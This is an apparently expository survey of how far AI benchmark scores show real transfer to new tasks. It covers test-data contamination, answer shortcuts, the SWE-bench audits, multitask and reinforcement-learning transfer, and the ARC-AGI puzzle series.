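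Critics of these test suites draw much of their evidence from how people choose the tasks. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of what language understanding requires. GLUE left out pragmatics (how context affects what a speaker means) and did not properly cover negation. It also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. A person can use knowledge of English in almost any English text, but knowledge of the world has no obvious limit, so a few tasks cannot sample it well.

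Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores across tasks. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but that someone sorting mushrooms to eat needs 99 per cent or more. A five-point gain therefore means different things on different tasks, and an average score doesn't show the difference.

The objection succeeds because GLUE's tasks were not a random sample, which Baxter's theorem requires. Having a finite number of tasks would not be enough to sustain it, since the theorem also works from a finite sample. Dhar and colleagues suggest choosing a new diverse and representative sample for each evaluation, which would stop suites from becoming outdated, but they still need to say what the sample represents. Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined jobs, and study broader abilities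 by other means, such as analysing errors and testing how changes to the inputs affect the results. Experiments that change the inputs have exposed several ways to do well on a suite without general ability.

### Test questions in the training data

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95 per cent. The problems are on the internet, so a model might have memorised the answers. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style from human writers and kept them unpublished. They describe the new set, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

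The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both sets.

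Among the newer models, the largest drop on the new problems was 8 per cent. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic not to need them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 per cent, solved over half of the new problems.

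So contamination inflated some scores but was not their main source. The result shows that strong models had learned school arithmetic. But a fresh arithmetic problem is only a new item within a known task, so the test did not measure how the models would do in a domain their training data did not cover.

### Shortcuts in the questions

A multiple-choice question can give away its answer through cues unrelated to its content. If the right option were usually the longest, for example, a student could pass an exam without studying the subject. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which changing only the order of the answers in MMLU lowered models' accuracy by up to 13 per cent.

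Someone who knows the answer still knows it after the options move, so part of those models' scores must have depended on position. The models may have memorised which letter was correct, or they may have favoured certain positions whatever the question. Reordering alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not detect clues in the wording, which stays the same.

### Repeated tuning to one test

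Developers can fit a model to a test without training it on its questions. They might try many versions and release the one with the best score, or collect training data that closely resembles the test.

The first method raises scores only slightly through luck alone. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 82.4 per cent on average. The best of 1,000 versions would score about 84 per cent. A gap of 8 points therefore suggests more than luck, such as real differences in how closely the versions fit the test.

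Zhang and colleagues tested several little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard on GSM1k, a set of fresh problems modeled on GSM8k, and many did substantially worse than on GSM8k itself. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test questions, since a model assigns a higher probability to text it has memorized. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but there were striking exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the GSM8k questions a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about how to solve GSM8k problems leaked through the grader. Searching the training data for copied questions would not detect this kind of leak.

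### Familiar tasks in an unfamiliar form

Someone who understands addition can learn to do it in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 8 + 1 is written 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made changes like this to 11 tasks that language models did well. They called the results counterfactual tasks. The reasoning stays the same while one of the usual conditions changes. For each task they also asked easier questions to check that the model had understood the change, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are some of GPT-4's results, in per cent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

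| Task | Usual form | Changed form | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program does (lists start at 0, then at 1) | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET (one rule inverted) | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

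Guessing would give 50 per cent on the chess task, so GPT-4 barely beat chance there even though it knew where the pieces stood.

When GPT-4 went from adding two-digit numbers to adding four-digit ones, its accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10, but from 74.0 to 9.1 per cent in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller in base 10 because GPT-4 had partly memorized addition in that base. The model also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

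A person would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues expect that people could do these tasks given enough time, though they did not test anyone. When they gave GPT-4 practice by putting 16 worked examples in the prompt, it reached 88.4 per cent in base 9 and 99.9 per cent in base 8. GPT-4 therefore carried most of its skill over to base 9 with a few examples, though it had carried over little without them.

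None of the changes created a new domain. Base 9 is an old idea, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included some of their variants. The gaps might have been larger under conditions entirely new to the model.

### What newer models do

Models later than GPT-4 reason at length before they answer, but the problem remained in 2025. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that subtle changes to 158 elementary-school reasoning problems often lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, two reasoning models among the best tested, by more than 60 per cent. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the well-known solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped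 but did not close the gap.

Results like these depend on how researchers pick the puzzles. Puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had instructions to make a famous puzzle trivial, check that large models still got it wrong, and try again if the models got it right. A collection built this way shows that models can fail on altered puzzles, but it cannot show how often they fail on such puzzles in general.

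*EsoLang-Bench* avoids this kind of selection by giving models the same 80 problems in common programming languages and in esoteric ones, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code repositories tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare. The top models, including GPT-5.4, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. When the prompt included an esoteric language's documentation, the best result was 11.2 per cent, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with up to five attempts and error messages after each. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

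The gap may be due to the difficulty of these languages as well as unfamiliarity with them, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A good human programmer would also struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck.

It also depended heavily on the harness. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, models could edit files and run code, and GPT-5.4 then averaged 99.7 per cent over four of the five languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program, so an agent can work in a language it knows and use that code to generate the Brainfuck. This is a sensible approach that a human programmer might also take, but it turns an unfamiliar job into a familiar one, so the scores are weaker evidence of how an agent would do on jobs it cannot translate in this way.

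### The SWE-bench audits of 2026

SWE-bench, a coding suite from 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, and selected 500 for an improved version called SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description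 never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out.

That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole suite. If all the problems outside the audit are sound, a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The best models therefore scored close to the maximum possible through skill alone.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini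 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate what share of the suite each model had seen. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination.

On the successor's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

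These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults and 482 by the higher one. At least 56 passes must therefore have come from broken tasks by the lower count, and at least 105 by the higher. Some tests let incomplete fixes through, but OpenAI gives this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks (4.1 per cent) by the first review and about 69 (9.4 per cent) by the second. In the other cases, models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out, unless the reviewers were too strict.

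A score on such a suite can understate a model's skill if faulty tests reject good work, or overstate it if the tests are lenient or the training data included test material.

### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites became popular because they let researchers check results quickly and let anyone repeat a measurement. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared data and a neutral scorer, partly because critics thought the field was impressed by glamorous theories that did not work. Researchers could then check results every hour instead of comparing them twice a year. Privately written tests lack some of these advantages, because outsiders cannot see the questions and so cannot rerun the tests. OpenAI now favours such tests, and some composite indices of AI ability include private questions.

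Scores on fixed suites are also some guide to performance on similar work. Wu and colleagues warn against dismissing ordinary tests. In most of their tasks, the models that did best on the usual form also did best on the changed one. *Recitation over Reasoning* reports a correlation of about 0.72 between scores on original and altered problems. In 2024, GSM8k was a reasonable guide to choosing a model for school arithmetic, at least among the leading models.

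However, while a correlation helps to rank models, it does not show how well any of them will do on changed tasks. The ranking also becomes less informative when models' scores cluster near the top. The six agents in the metaprogramming study scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but differed widely on the esoteric languages, where the standard deviation was 36.

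### A checklist for suite scores

These questions help to judge whether a score says anything about transfer:

- Did the developers know the tasks, or the types of task, before they finished the system? If they did, the score measures breadth.
- How does the system do on fresh items that people wrote after its training ended? A small gap makes memorization less likely, but shows only that the system can handle new items of a known kind.
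- What happens when one rule changes, and did the testers check that the system understood the change?
- How many versions did the developers try on the suite before they reported a score?
- Did anyone audit the successes as well as the failures? OpenAI's first audit chose problems that a model had often failed, so it could have missed tests that were too easy to pass.
- How did the testers choose the tasks? Tasks that they kept because models failed them say little about typical performance.
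- Which tools, examples and attempts did the system have? GPT-5.4's results on the esoteric languages ranged from near zero to near perfect, depending on the answer.

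## When training on many tasks teaches a model to learn new ones, 2020 to 2026

To test whether training on many tasks also makes a model better at learning new ones, researchers have to give it a task it has not practised, with an explanation or a few examples, and measure how well it does.

Until 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described a task to OpenAI's GPT-3 in ordinary language, often with some worked examples, and let the model continue the text without changing its weights. They called this in-context learning. Their "zero-shot" prompts contained no examples, and their "few-shot" prompts typically contained 10 to 100.

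GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent on a set of trivia questions with no examples in the prompt and 71.2 per cent with many, so most of the knowledge it needed was already in its weights. Examples made a bigger difference on word puzzles. GPT-3 solved 38.6 per cent of puzzles that rotate the letters of a word when the prompt included 100 examples, but could rarely solve any without them. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the puzzles from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, though they could not rule out that some did. GPT-3 never spelled a word backwards correctly, even with examples.

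Examples can help someone recognize a familiar task or learn a new one. A person who knows whist may recognize it after seeing one hand, while a person who doesn't will need many to work out the rules. Both do better with examples, so improvement alone doesn't show that someone is learning a new game. Brown and colleagues could not tell which of these GPT-3 was doing, and thought that it varied by task. They wrote that translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling words or using invented ones seemed most likely to be learned from the examples. They added that it isn't clear what humans learn from scratch either.

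### Training on some types of task and testing on others

GPT-3's training included tasks only where they happened to appear in its text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a model on tasks deliberately. They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, and grouped them into 12 clusters by type of task. For each test, they held out one cluster and fine-tuned a separate copy of a Google language model on the rest. When they tested whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they also left paraphrasing out of its training, because the two tasks are so similar.

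The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. To test whether the variety of training tasks mattered, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven.

The benefit depended on model size and on the instructions. Models with 68 billion parameters or more improved on held-out tasks, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without instructions, the model did much worse on unseen tasks. FLAN also beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where instructions add little. Much of what carried over was therefore probably skill at following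 instructions, which helps with many tasks but is not the same as skill at each of them.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, a similar model trained with four types of task held out at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. When its developers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, median scores on the held-out tests rose both times. Unlike FLAN's method, T0's also helped a model with only 3 billion parameters. T0's developers suggested that a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts might explain the difference.

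Both experiments support the idea that training on many tasks helps a model with other tasks, but "held out" means only that a type of task was missing from the fine-tuning. The base models had already been trained on a large part of the web. The T0 team checked that text for leaked test data, but also pointed out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which directly trains a model for a trivia test. The tests were also standard ones that the developers knew well, and nearly all involved reading and writing English. FLAN and T0 therefore show transfer between types of language task, which is narrower than transfer to a new domain.

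### From recalling problems to solving new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough to count, unlike those in a large part of the web. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. Each example consists of eight random numbers, **x**, and a result, *y*. The result is the sum of each number in **x** times its counterpart in **w**, plus random noise. A small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives up to 16 such examples and predicts the next *y*.

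The researchers trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, *M*, then tested them on lists they had never met. They compared the transformers with two mathematical rules for estimating **w**. The first uses only the *M* training tasks:

ŵ = Σ *p*ᵢ **w**ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²)

*E*ᵢ is the total squared error that known task *i* makes on the examples so far, and σ² measures the noise. The estimate is an average of the known tasks, in which those that fit the examples best count most. No rule can do better if every task comes from the training set. The second rule, ridge regression, has no list of known tasks:

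ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

X and **y** contain the examples, and I is the identity matrix. This rule finds the numbers that fit the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best possible rule if **w** can be any list drawn from the bell-shaped distribution that produced the training tasks.

A case with one hidden number instead of eight shows how the rules differ. Suppose the training tasks are *w* = −1 and *w* = 1, and the new task is *w* = 0.4. With the noise setting from the experiment (σ² = 0.25), and examples that all happen to have *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.4, the estimates are:

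| Examples seen | Recalling known tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

On a new task, the first rule gives more weight to a wrong answer as examples accumulate, while ridge regression approaches the right one. On a known task, the first rule is more accurate. If *w* is 1 and the first example is *x* = 1, *y* = 1, the first rule estimates 1.00 after that example, while ridge regression estimates only 0.80.

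Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the first rule, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and supplied more examples of each. Below a threshold number of tasks, the extra examples pushed the transformer towards recall and made it worse at new tasks, while above the threshold they made it better at them. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main model and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. The larger model's higher threshold fits Baxter's requirement that a program with more freedom to fit each task be trained on more tasks.

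A transformer above the threshold might still be relying on an approximate memory of its training tasks. The researchers tested this by comparing it with a method that treats each training task as a range of similar tasks. Even with the range that worked best on new tasks, this method did worse than the transformer. They also lengthened the hidden lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of training tasks needed to have one close to every possible list grows exponentially with the list's length. The transformer had evidently learned a method that works on more than its training tasks and others close to them.

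It is less clear why the transformer does this, because recall would have given a lower error on the training problems. The method is also narrow. Ridge regression solves any task of this one form, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the transformer could fit a curve.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with pictures. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels and swapping the labels. In one task, the right label for every 3 might be 7. The transformer saw a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next picture.

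With few training tasks, the model memorized them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which known task it had, so it improved as it saw more of them, but only on tasks it had been trained on. With 8,192 or more tasks, it also improved on new ones. After training only on digits, it learned to classify other pictures from 99 labelled examples. The table compares it with a network that learns by adjusting its weights after each example. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 per cent.

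| Pictures | Transformer trained on digit tasks | Network that adjusts its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing tasks. Its results on photographs were weak, but the other method also struggled with so few examples, so this is not clear evidence against transfer. This experiment goes further than the regression one because its test pictures came from collections not used in training, although every test still involved sorting pictures into ten classes.

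This kind of transfer works only between tasks that share structure. *One for All* (2026) trained transformers to learn robot-arm tasks from experience in the prompt. Models trained on one task did well across four that involve placing or sliding objects, but failed at pressing a button. In the study's mathematical model, the same setting works for all four tasks, while pressing a button requires a very different one.

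### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

By 2025, developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This training is narrow, so any gains in other domains have to come from something they share with the training domains.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. These are average scores over four tests of each kind:

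| | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7, perhaps partly because it had trouble with the required answer format. Without that test, the average still rose by almost ten points, and the score on a coding test rose from 29.7 to 40.6. The methods differ most in the last row, where imitation made performance much worse. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choices less than imitation did, so part of its advantage was that the model forgot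 less.

Other experiments found less consistent transfer between domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning, then calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy in each of the other three domains. This minimum was higher than the base model's in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most. Mathematics benefited least from training on other domains, and training on database queries made performance in mathematics worse. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which training on mathematics alone raised logic puzzle scores by 13.35 per cent but lowered coding scores by 3.23 per cent.

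On visual tasks, *Gym-V* (2026) found that broad training helped in other domains, but narrow training could hurt because a model may learn a default strategy that is wrong elsewhere. Transfer between multi-turn games was limited.

The gains that transfer to new tasks may depend little on the subject of the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on chat prompts, using a second model to rate the answers. This improved their mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and did not reason at length before answering, so larger reasoning models may differ. But if training on chat raises mathematics scores that much, training on mathematics probably brings out ability the model already had more than it teaches new mathematics.

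A larger and more recent model shows something similar within programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gave Kimi K2.7 Code further training on 1,700 expert-built, multi-step coding tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, including two with harnesses it had never used in training. The 20-point gain represents only four more tasks solved, from 1 to 5 out of 20, but those tasks took several hours, longer than any in the training. Because the model already had most of the relevant knowledge, the researchers concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work". That could be useful in many domains, but the tests covered only programming.

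### New strategies, or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only helps a model choose among strategies it already has, the model's success in a new domain will be limited by what it learned in its original training. Researchers usually investigate this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The score for a single attempt measures reliability, while the score for hundreds of attempts gives some idea of what the model can do at all.

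*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their trained versions this way, and concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training could also narrow the range of problems a model could solve. For example, suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. It has about a 92 per cent chance of solving each one within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers its rate on the second to zero, average success at one attempt rises from 1 to 45 per cent, but average success within 256 attempts falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

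A fall in pass@256 therefore shows that the model lost some ability, but it may also have gained some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and some of them became solvable during training. Part of that could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and could then succeed in the next 256 without any training. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to luck. Updating the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight raised its overall pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems it often solved tended to lower it.

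*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which training expands a model's capability if the trained model can solve at least one problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. If both can solve a problem but the trained model does so more often, training has only improved efficiency. However, a language model normally gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce any solution, and training could never expand capability by this definition. Any practical test therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and whether an ability counts as new depends on that limit.

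The two views also differ less when a problem has many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning builds complex reasoning out of simple skills the model already had.

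Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how well the tested models could already do the tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that training mostly improves how a model selects among its existing behaviours on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise traces many conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task.

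Outside guidance can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve, added guidance from a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate the new methods. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. Because the new methods came from the teacher, this is evidence that models can absorb strategies, not that they invent them. Sometimes a model doesn't need a new method. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) found that, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, training can stall because the model keeps using the wrong strategy when it has a better one available.

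All of this training ends before release. Test-time training, which contestants have used on the ARC puzzles, instead adjusts a model's weights on the few examples of a new task before the model answers. The training procedure becomes part of the system being tested, so the system can store what it learns in its weights as well as in its prompt. A fair comparison then has to count the extra training as part of the system's experience.

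### Transfer or interpolation?

One reading of these results is that enough breadth produces transfer. The experiments with regression and pictures show that this can happen, because the same network recalled its training tasks when there were few and learned new ones when there were many. FLAN and T0 improved on held-out tasks as their training became more varied. A foundation model is trained on far more varied data than any of these, so it may have crossed many thresholds between recalling tasks and learning new ones.

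On the other reading, a foundation model's training data are so broad that few domains are left unseen, and apparent transfer is interpolation between closely spaced examples. The model would fail in a domain far from all of those examples, much as the robot-arm models failed at the button. In the base-9 tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's poor score without examples fits this reading. When it improved with examples, it may have been learning or recognizing a form of arithmetic from its training text.

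The dispute is partly about what counts as interpolation. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that all transfer relies on shared structure, such as the common form of the tasks in the regression experiment. If using shared structure counts as interpolation, all transfer is interpolation, including transfer by people. The useful question is how abstract the shared structure can be before a model stops benefiting from it.

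Either reading may be good enough for everyday work, since few of the jobs people give a model may come from unseen domains. The two readings lead to different predictions for those few jobs.

To tell them apart, researchers would need to control what a model trains on. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) does this on a small scale, using an artificial language of symbols in which the researchers choose both the original training data and the later problems. A decisive experiment would train several models on the same amount of data from different numbers of domains, then test them all in a domain none had seen. The researchers would also train the models again without the domains most similar to the test domain.

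If breadth produces transfer, models trained on more domains should learn the new domain from fewer examples, even after similar domains are removed from training. If breadth produces only interpolation, removing those domains should eliminate most of the advantage, and adding more unrelated ones should not restore it. The shape of the learning curve would also help distinguish the two. A model that is identifying a known task should improve quickly and then stall, possibly at a wrong answer, as the recall rule did in the example with one hidden number, while a model that is learning should keep improving.

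Outsiders can run only part of this experiment on a released model. They can invent a domain after the model's training cutoff, choose rules that conflict with familiar ones, and test whether the model keeps improving as it gets more examples. Continued improvement would be good evidence of learning, but failure would be harder to interpret because the domain might be difficult. Having a group of people learn the same rules from the same examples would show how difficult it is.

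## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, 2019 to 2026: from near zero to near saturation

In 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It is a collection of small visual puzzles, each with a different hidden rule that solvers have to infer from a few examples. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later test in the same series. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, while the best models of 2026 solve almost all of them. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise comes from a better ability to handle new problems and how much from familiarity with this type of puzzle.

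### One puzzle in words

Suppose the first example's input is a black grid with a small red square near the top, a long blue bar across the middle and a small green square near the bottom. The output grid has only the blue bar. The rule could be to keep anything blue, keep the largest shape, or remove the top and bottom shapes.

The second example has, from top to bottom, a yellow L, a red cross, a grey dot and a large blue square. Only the cross and the dot are left in the finished grid. This rules out "keep the blue shapes" and "keep the largest shape", but "remove the top and bottom shapes" still fits. The solver then gets a new grid, for example with five shapes, and has to produce the whole finished grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though ARC allows two attempts.

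A typical puzzle has three examples. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. People see the grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour.

### Core knowledge, hidden puzzles and human scores

Any small set of examples fits many rules, some very strange. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that ARC therefore assumes solvers prefer simple rules built from core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four.

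The restriction is meant to make comparisons fair. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a puzzle in written English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems not trained on a lot of text. But core knowledge has no clear limits. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) calls it "enormously open-ended", because even recognizing an object can depend on context. For example, two touching red squares might be one object in one puzzle and two in another.

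Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 hidden. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a semi-private set of hidden puzzles, which carries some risk of a leak because the puzzles are sent to the companies' servers. It reserves a separate private set for the final scores in its contests.

Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend on who takes the test. Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles, and between them they solved every one. In a larger study cited by Beger and colleagues, people averaged 64 per cent, even though they were tested on public puzzles, which are somewhat easier.

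For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, ARC Prize recruited over 400 untrained people to try the puzzles. Most took the test at one venue in San Diego (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved. All the puzzles are therefore solvable, but one that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify.

### Program search and early language models

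The first successful method was program search. Developers write a library of operations on grids, such as rotating a shape or removing the largest one. A computer tries combinations until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output, then applies it to the new grid. This method solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles in a 2020 contest on Kaggle. Most AI approaches stayed below that level until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

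Such a program can find rules its developers never thought of, but only by combining operations they supplied. The search also becomes impractical as rules get longer. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. According to the survey, most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps, so the test was more vulnerable to brute force than Chollet had intended. He later estimated that basic enumeration could have solved up to half of the test. A score below 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence of an ability to learn.

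Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored 0, GPT-4 scored close to 0, and GPT-4o reached 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). MMLU scores nearly doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the models had become much broader without getting noticeably better at ARC. The format may have been part of the difficulty, since a vertical line is easier to see in a picture than in rows of numbers.

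### Training on the puzzle itself

The leading entries in the 2024 contest used test-time training on a language model. Before answering a new puzzle, such a system makes extra practice material from the puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. It can hide the output of one example, predict it from the others, and adjust its weights when the prediction is wrong.

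Beger and colleagues put the highest score in that contest at about 54 per cent, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists a team called MindsAI as the winner with 55.5. Both scores are well above what models with fixed weights had managed, which suggests that the early models failed partly because they had no good way to learn from the examples. But the developers knew what kind of puzzle was coming. For example, they built into the practice the fact that rotating all the grids usually leaves a valid puzzle.

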